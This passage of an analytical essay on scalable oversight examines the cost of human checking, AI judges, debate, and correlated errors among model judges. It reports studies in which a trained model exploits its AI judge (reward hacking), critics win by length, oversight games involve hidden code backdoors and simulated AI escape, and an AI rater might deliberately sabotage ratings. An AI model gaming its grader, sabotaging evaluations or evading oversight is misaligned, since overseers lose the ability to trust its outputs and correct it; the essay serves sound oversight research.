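AI judges can also disagree about what a rule means. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used them to find solutions to hard science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. For example, a model might find a number by repeatedly narrowing a range when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. Given the same 300 solutions, Claude flagged 25.8%, Gemini 26.4% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. GPT-5.2 responded to stricter rules by flagging more, so the researchers used a majority vote. The remaining errors were mostly shortcuts the judges missed on problems too hard for them. Anyone relying on such a judge would therefore need to check it most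 carefully on the hardest problems, where people are likely to struggle too.

### When AI helps a person judge

An AI critic lists possible faults in a piece of work, and a person decides which are real. The person still gives the verdict but has less to search through. However, a critic can invent faults or persuade the person to accept a wrong answer. Jain and colleagues cite a study in which CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with CriticGPT did no better than the model alone.

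Jain and colleagues got better results by asking people only about the cases where the AI was unsure. They built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and had it judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users, 50 times each. They measured its confidence in each sentence as the share of usable verdicts that matched the most common one. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they used people's majority verdict instead.

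| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people deciding the 280 unsure cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

Having people check only 15% of the sentences cut errors by more than a quarter compared with using the AI alone. This worked because people did better than the AI on the 280 uncertain cases (71.3% against 60.5%), even though they did worse overall.

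When raters saw only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were more likely to repeat its mistakes. The benefit of help faded with practice. In a later round, raters' unaided accuracy was much higher than before, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

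If people check only the sentences the AI is unsure about, they miss the errors it makes confidently. At 91.3% accuracy, about 167 sentences still had the wrong verdict. Only about 43 of these were among the 280 that people judged. The AI was confident about the other 124 or so, so no person would have seen them under this system.

### Different mistakes, and how to find them

Combining people and AI helps only if they make different mistakes and there is a way to tell which to believe. Two studies that covered more kinds of task found that the first condition is much easier to meet than the second.

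*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared over 420 people with GPT-5-mini on 1,886 questions about facts, reasoning, long documents and deception. With one set of 300 questions left out, on which the AI was nearly perfect, choosing between the human and AI answers by confidence gave 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the AI alone. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, but the AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence didn't show which questions those were.

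On the questions where the AI was least confident, people alone got 28.4% right and the AI got 37.7%. This is the reverse of the fact-checker result, so passing hard questions to people can lower accuracy. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, they reached 38.3%, mostly by accepting correct suggestions.

Splitting questions into smaller parts helped people with long documents and fact-finding, but not with detecting deception. The researchers suggest this was because the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive.

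Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks closer to real oversight, including spotting unsafe plans and deceptive behaviour by AI agents. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, took the most common answer of three people as the human verdict, and compared it with the verdict of a Claude Sonnet model.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
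|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People got 62.5% right and the AI 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 78.0%, so people could in principle correct more than a third of the AI's mistakes.

Help from the AI made people less likely to correct its mistakes. In one version, people saw three possible answers from the model, with reasons, in random order. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions the model had got wrong, but rose on those it had got right, so their overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%. In another version, Gemini split each question into parts and suggested answers to most of them. Overall accuracy rose slightly to 64.5%, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini had got wrong. Help also reduced the share of detailed unsafe plans that people recognised, from 89.7%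 to 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the version.

An average accuracy score would not show this loss. A company might see its buyers agree with the AI more often and conclude that both had improved, when the buyers had stopped catching the AI's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove the help caused the changes. The assistants also couldn't search the web, although the standalone models could on two of the eight question sets. The researchers recommend testing whether asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's would preserve more corrections.

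They also tried to choose automatically between human and AI answers, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. They picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, which should make the method look better than it is. On average, it still scored 0.3 points lower than always using whichever of the two was more accurate. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to achieve the potential gain of more than ten points.

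### Two AIs argue and a person decides

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. The judge is still a person, whose verdicts would supply the reward in training.

In theory, debate needs very little of a judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, analyse a method called cross-examination. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of a long calculation. The other, Bob, either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the calculation has m steps, the judge has to read at most

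log₂(m) + 3

bits. For a billion steps, this is about 33 bits, most of which simply say which step Bob chose. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) likewise treats human judgement as something a debate should consult as few times as possible.

These results assume that the question breaks down into steps the judge can check without error and that an honest debater can always find the flaw. A dispute about a supplier contract might depend on a single step, such as whether the supplier can survive the new price. A person might need a week to check that step, and might still get it wrong.

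Experiments with people have found smaller benefits from debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 sessions with a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned side. When the adviser argued against a correct first answer, participants gave up that answer about half the time.

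*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in experiments with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of unfamiliar scientific and technological questions, in turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question as a group after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

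These gains are encouraging, but each question had only two possible answers, so 57.6% is not much better than guessing. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total.

The AI judges in the same study benefited less consistently from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even so, all five proprietary models were more accurate before debate than people were after it, at least when the researchers hadn't instructed the models to hold false beliefs. But the models may have seen some of the answers in training, and the researchers had chosen participants so that many would start out wrong.

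### When the judge of the debate is also an AI

Replacing the human judge would save much more time, and some experiments suggest that a weak AI judge can supervise a stronger model. Elasky and colleagues had one model propose answers to programming and logic problems, a second agree or disagree, and a weaker model decide whether each answer was right. Adding the second model helped in three of five model pairings, where the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers than it did with the first model alone.

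Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Developers could test both conditions before relying on such a judge, but they would need questions with known answers. The rule is tentative because it is based on only five pairings.

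In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on hard mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In ordinary RLAIF, the comparison, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, so the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and was rewarded in that role whenever the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that for many more training steps. A model rewarded by an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training with an answer key.

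The stability matters more than the two extra points, because without an answer key developers can't tell when to stop training.

No person judged any of the solutions, but people had to intervene in the design. In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers fixed this by penalising critiques over a limit of up to 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The limit may keep critics from explaining complicated mistakes. On a task without an answer key, it might have been harder to notice that the critic was winning through length.

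### Whether oversight keeps up with ability

Christiano's slow overseer could in principle start a chain in which each generation of AI helps people train the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would hold. They had models of different abilities play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where a lead of 400 points means people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each game rises with general ability.

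| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success against an AI 400 points stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side of an argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks best only because an overseer who picked sides at random would succeed half the time.

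These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps. Several small steps can work better than one large one, because each overseer faces an opponent only slightly stronger than itself. But every step has to succeed, so if each of three steps works 90% of the time, the whole chain works 73% of the time.

The games also differed in who gained from greater ability. In debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attacker more, but mainly because stronger attackers wrote more working backdoors. Those backdoors were no harder to spot.

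These figures are poor forecasts of real failures. The models were only pretending to be hostile, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and a simulated escape is much easier than a real one. A real overseer could also combine several methods and check more than once. The figures do show that an overseer can't safely assume it will improve as fast as the system it oversees.

### How small the human share can get

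Optimists think that human input can shrink to a small audited sample. Christiano's main reason is that the amount of feedback people must supply depends on how hard it is to learn what they approve of, not on how hard the task is. A particle accelerator might be a thousand times harder to design than a toaster, but people's wishes about it need not be a thousand times harder to learn. The fact-checking study supports a milder version of the optimists' view, since people judged 15% of the sentences and the combined result was better than either people or the AI achieved alone.

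One optimist has suggested that an AI could predict what a committee of people would decide about the AI's own proposals. If the predictions were accurate, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Researchers who work on combining human and AI judgement replied that somebody would still have to check the predictions, and keep checking them as people's values changed.

The reply is sound, but the optimist could accept it and still expect the committee to meet very rarely. A more serious problem is that the audit is hardest where people judge worst. If the committee misunderstands a proposal, an AI that predicts its decision perfectly will reproduce the misunderstanding, and the same committee will find nothing wrong when it audits the AI. Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the rating process, in which case its past agreement with people would be weak evidence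 about its future ratings.

Developers could test the two views by training several generations of models with an AI judge and a fixed number of human judgements, on tasks whose true answers they keep hidden until the end. The results would favour the optimists if accuracy held up as the models got stronger, and the critics if each generation needed more human judgements or if accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues' experiment is an early version of this test, with one generation, one subject and no human judgements.

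Developers could also have experts spend ten times as long on cases that an ordinary reviewer and an AI judge both approved. If the experts nearly always agreed with the approvals, a small, quick audit would be much easier to trust. If they often found mistakes, the gap between A and R would have been wrong.

The company with the contract agent could try this on its own deals, but it would learn about rare disasters slowly. Reviewing the correspondence behind 100 approved deals, at three hours each, would cost $30,000. If one deal in 2,000 ruins a supplier, that review would have a 95% chance of finding no such deal. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 2,000, the company would have to review about 6,000 deals and find no ruined supplier, which would cost $1.8 million. An AI judge could reduce that cost by flagging a small number of possibly dangerous deals for people to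 read. But to show that the judge flags the right deals, the company would need examples of ruinous deals that the judge had not seen before, and people would have to find or invent them.

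## Whether the limit remains once a trained model can be copied

Few companies could justify spending $1.8 million to review 6,000 deals. But if 100 companies used the same agent, they could split the cost at $18,000 each. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, and every copy keeps what people taught the original. If people never had to add anything for a new copy or a new task, human judgement would stop being much of a limit once enough people used the model, and the fifth premise of the argument would be false.

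### One-off and per-task costs

The cost of human judgement per task is

F/N + h

where F is the one-off cost of human judgement for a model, N is the number of tasks that all its copies do, and h is the cost of the human judgement each task needs. Suppose F is $100 million, the copies do a billion tasks, and a person paid $60 an hour spends six minutes checking each one. Then F/N is 10 cents and h is $6. If the copies did ten times as many tasks, the total would fall only from $6.10 to $6.01.

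In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had people decide whether AI-written research reports and the records of coding agents met particular requirements. The 2,458 yes-or-no verdicts took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes each, with two groups judging every item independently, so six minutes is not especially slow.

A developer can save most of this money by checking only some of the tasks. The table assumes that 2% of results are wrong and that a check catches every mistake.

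| Share of tasks checked | Human cost per task | Total human cost | Mistakes nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.10 | $100 million | 20 million |
| 1% | $0.16 | $160 million | 19.8 million |
| 10% | $0.70 | $700 million | 18 million |
| All | $6.10 | $6.1 billion | 0 |

Checking 1% of tasks instead of all of them cuts the cost by 97% but leaves 99% of the mistakes in place.

A developer may have to pay the one-off cost again for each new model. If it replaced its model three times a year and paid the full $100 million each time, F/N would rise to 30 cents. That is small compared with the $6 it costs to check one task, but it is five times the 6 cents per task that it costs to check 1% of tasks. Whether people have to teach each new model from scratch therefore matters more as the developer checks fewer tasks.

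### Reusing old feedback for a new model

Developers can train many image classifiers on one set of labelled photographs, because the correct label for a photograph doesn't depend on the classifier. In Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, Christiano explains why reusing data in this way often doesn't work for systems that learn from people's judgements of their outputs. A new model produces answers that nobody has rated, and its answers keep changing during training. A model that acts in the world also affects which situations it faces. If a new contract agent makes more aggressive opening offers, suppliers will send replies that the old agent never received, and nobody will have judged how to respond to them.

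A developer could instead train every model to imitate a fixed set of human answers. But this treats a good answer as wrong if it differs from the human one, and it doesn't teach the model to outperform the people who wrote the answers. Christiano suggests using a reward model and asking people only about the most informative cases. He also thinks comparisons may remain useful for longer than scores. An answer that earned eight out of ten when an early model wrote it might deserve five when a later model does, but it would still be better than the answer it beat.

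Old feedback carries over to some extent. The Rufus-Air developers trained their model with an existing reward model and no new human labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test of learning from second-hand labels. They used small models, already trained on a task, to label new examples, then trained larger models on those labels. Averaged over 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of models, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' own 79.2%. Training on correct labels would have raised it to 86.3%, so the second-hand labels provided about two-thirds of the gain available from correct ones.

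These tasks all had known answers, and the larger models weren't trained to win a grader's approval. When Gao and colleagues trained language models hard against a fixed reward model, the quality of their outputs rose and then fell. Old feedback can probably be used to train a new model part of the way, but people then have to judge the new model's outputs. F therefore recurs with each model, though perhaps not in full.

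### New tasks and new users

A new task can raise questions that nobody thought to ask. Suppose the contract agent learned to negotiate with packaging suppliers and then has to negotiate with a firm that provides security guards. The company may care what the guards earn, even though pay never came up with the packaging suppliers.

General skills often transfer to new tasks without new labels. Almost all the instructions OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022 were in English. The model could still follow instructions in other languages, though it sometimes answered in English, and it could answer questions about code, which were rare in the data. This shows that a model can learn to follow instructions well beyond the kinds it was trained on, but it may not be able to predict what this company thinks about guards' wages. The agent could ask, and a two-minute answer would cost $2 and apply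 to every later contract for guards.

OpenAI also tested whether feedback transfers between people. Reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose judgements were in the training data, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The drop is small, but OpenAI had hired and instructed both groups, so the labellers were probably more alike than the users of a popular product.

Teaching a model how one user differs from the rest costs fairly little. In the GATE experiments, five-minute interviews improved GPT-4's predictions of people's answers. At $60 an hour, a five-minute interview costs $5, or half a cent per task for a user who gives the model 1,000 tasks. The company with 20,000 supplier contracts pays 50 cents per contract to set its priorities, compared with $50 to read one. Learning the differences between users therefore adds a cost per user, which is much easier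 to spread than a cost per task. These differences are a more serious problem when many people share one system and it can't satisfy them all.

### When wants and circumstances change

A model may also need new judgements because its users change their minds or the world changes. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano proposes that people keep judging a small random share of a system's decisions after its release, and that developers keep training it on the results. People choose which decisions to judge only after the system has made them, so it can't behave differently in the judged cases. If it does well on average in those cases, it should also do well on average in the others. Christiano thinks most uses will need less strict oversight.

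In the earlier example, judging 1% of tasks costs 6 cents per task, and this cost continues for as long as the system runs, so it belongs in h. This fits Catalini and colleagues' view of alignment as continuing maintenance.

Small samples are slow to reveal a change that affects few cases. If the company with 20,000 contracts reads 1% of them, it reads about four a week. If a new tariff made one contract in fifty harmful, the company would read a harmful one about every three months. The agent could learn about the tariff sooner from the news, without new labels, but it couldn't learn that way about a change of mind that the purchasing manager has told nobody about.

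### What checking one copy shows about the others

Checks on the model itself don't have to be repeated for each copy, but checks on the facts of a case have to be done each time. If people find out that one copy of the agent tends to give up penalties for late delivery, they know this about every copy. Somebody still has to look into whether a particular supplier can survive a lower price.

Copying therefore also makes some of the checking cheaper. If one contract in 2,000 would ruin a supplier, a company that reads a random 5% of its 20,000 contracts a year would need 240 years to collect 120 examples of such contracts. If 100 companies with the same agent each read 5% and shared what they found, they would read 100,000 contracts a year and find about 50 ruinous ones. They would collect 120 examples in less than two and a half years, and each would still pay $50,000 a year. The developer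 could then use the examples to look for a common cause and correct it in every copy.

This would require competitors to share confidential contracts or trust somebody else to read them. The readers would also have to be able to recognise a ruinous contract. If the developer changed the agent, some of the examples might no longer be relevant.

### How many judges a thousand copies are worth

A company could also have copies of the model check each case. Copies are cheap enough to run that they could read every contract, and a thousand of them could vote on each one. The vote is less reliable the more often the copies make the same mistakes.

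Suppose n judges score the same piece of work. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation p. The variance of the sum of the errors has n terms of σ², one for each judge, and n(n − 1) terms of pσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)p) / n

The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

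m = n / (1 + (n − 1)p)

so m is the effective number of independent judges. However many judges there are, m never exceeds 1/p.

| Correlation of errors (p) | 9 judges are worth | 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Answers from copies of one model aren't perfectly correlated, because they vary randomly from run to run. Asking many copies averages out that variation but leaves the mistakes the model makes almost every time.

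*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses a stricter arrangement, in which a result passes only if every check accepts it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a judge always misses the same 10% of errors and has a 30% chance of missing each of the others on each check. One check lets through 37% of errors, two let through 18%, and five let through 10.2%. No number of checks can bring this below 10%. If the five checks were independent and each missed 37% of errors, less than 1% would get through.

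Copies may be especially poor at checking each other. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

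Using models from different companies helps less than the number of models suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

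Voting barely improved accuracy. The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine judges who were individually just as fallible, but erred independently, would have reached 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The questions were often ambiguous, which may explain some of the shared errors, but on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. By a rougher estimate, ten people were equivalent to 5.8 independent judges on the full set, though people had also defined the right answers.

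*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar overlap in a different task, labelling products for online shops. Its 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, so even two or three independent opinions can be useful.

Better models seem to have more mistakes in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be, though the 60% figure doesn't measure p, which depends on whether two models are wrong on the same questions. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even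 when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

These shared mistakes affect how models grade each other. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge and marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model made by Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges in the study gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

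A single AI judge can be useful even if extra copies of it add little, because it can be about as accurate as a person. In Peng and colleagues' test, the best model on the research reports scored 94.7%, compared with 94.5% for people. The best model on coding records scored 89.4%, compared with 90.5% for people.

### What different models, prompts and tools add

Changing the prompt has very little effect on how many judges the panel is equivalent to. Kohli reworded the instructions, reversed the order of the possible answers and made the models' outputs more random, and the figure was between 2.15 and 2.17 each time. It fell to 1.94 when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

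The evidence on changing the model is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, even a large panel would be worth at most about 1.9 independent judges within a family, or 2.9 across families. In Kohli's study, the difference was much smaller, and the three most similar pairs were all of models from different companies. Using a judge that isn't a language model may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that the errors of decision models, another kind of AI judge, were correlated with those of language models.

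A second model may still notice things that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by a model from another company found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer, so the benefit may have come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model did no better than Claude alone. Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades* recommends testing a judge on mistakes the model really makes, so people need to collect new examples when the model changes.

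Giving judges different information should help more than giving them different prompts. If a contract doesn't mention that the supplier is nearly bankrupt, a thousand copies that read only the contract will all lack that fact. One copy with access to the supplier's accounts could find out. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies a similar idea to factual claims. When a panel approves a claim but the panel's agreement looks unreliable, the system sends the claim to be checked against outside evidence.

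Using more judges also requires more computation. According to *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a group of AI verifiers can greatly reduce the number of undetected errors, but every verifier has to process every item. Random audits require little computation by comparison, but they catch few errors.

### More copies make more work to check

Copying also increases the amount of work that needs checking. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If agents' work grew 4.6-fold each year and people did the same amount of checking, a company that checked 10% of the work this year would check 2.2% next year and 0.5% the year after.

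Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers are likely to produce through 2027. If the agents used today's best models and never stopped, they could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. If a person needed six minutes to check each hour of that work, checking all of it would take 14 million to 70 million full-time reviewers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. Checking only 1% of the work would take 140,000 to 700,000 reviewers.

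This is an estimate of what the hardware could do. Data centres may open late, and companies may not have enough work for so many agents. But agents can work much faster than people, so an hour of their work could take longer to check than an hour of a person's.

Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose a contract agent has a 1% chance of having a serious flaw. If 100 companies used agents with independent flaws, one company on average would have a flawed agent. If they all used copies of the same agent, the average would be the same, but there would be a 1% chance that all 100 companies had the flaw. A supplier that lost one customer because of a flawed agent might find others, but it couldn't if every customer's agent made the same mistake.

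Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used one model that always gave the same ranking, 75% would get none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the models may have been right to reject them. But when one model misjudged an applicant, the others would often have misjudged that applicant too.

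A shared flaw is easier to correct than many separate ones. If one company notices that the agent misreads a clause, the developer can fix every copy with one update. Widespread copying is therefore most dangerous when a flaw does harm before anyone notices it, or when the harm can't be undone.

### When the limit disappears, shrinks or tightens

The limit disappears for work that people can safely leave unchecked. Programs already check some of this work for them; Lean, for example, checks proofs once people have agreed on what to prove. Other work is safe to leave unchecked because mistakes are rare or do little harm. At an error rate of 2%, a $6 check that catches every mistake is worth making only when a mistake costs more than $300. At an error rate of 0.1%, a mistake would have to cost more than $6,000. As models become more reliable, people can reasonably leave more of their work unchecked,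 provided they know the error rate. Copying helps because one large audit can measure the error rate for all the copies.

For riskier work, the limit shrinks if AI judges can pick out the few cases that people need to see. Judges that make different mistakes from the original agent, or have information it lacked, will do this better than more copies of it. People also have less to do if a model can learn what a new user wants in a few minutes and recognise when a new task raises a question it should ask.

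The limit tightens if mistakes become harder to notice faster than they become rarer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five benchmarks and found that larger models and further training brought large gains in accuracy, but the models' explanations were no more helpful for spotting wrong answers, and sometimes less so. Reviewers can catch a smaller share of mistakes without letting more through if the model makes fewer of them. If an old model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its mistakes, 4% of its results contain an uncaught mistake. If a new model is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers need to catch only 20% of its mistakes to match that rate. But if the new model also does 4.6 times as much work, the rate has to fall below 0.9% to keep the total number of uncaught mistakes from rising.

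Frequent updates also tighten the limit, because an audit of one version may not apply to the next. If the developer of the contract agent released a new version every four months, the 100 companies would find about 17 ruinous contracts from each version, then have to work out whether the next version still made the same mistakes.
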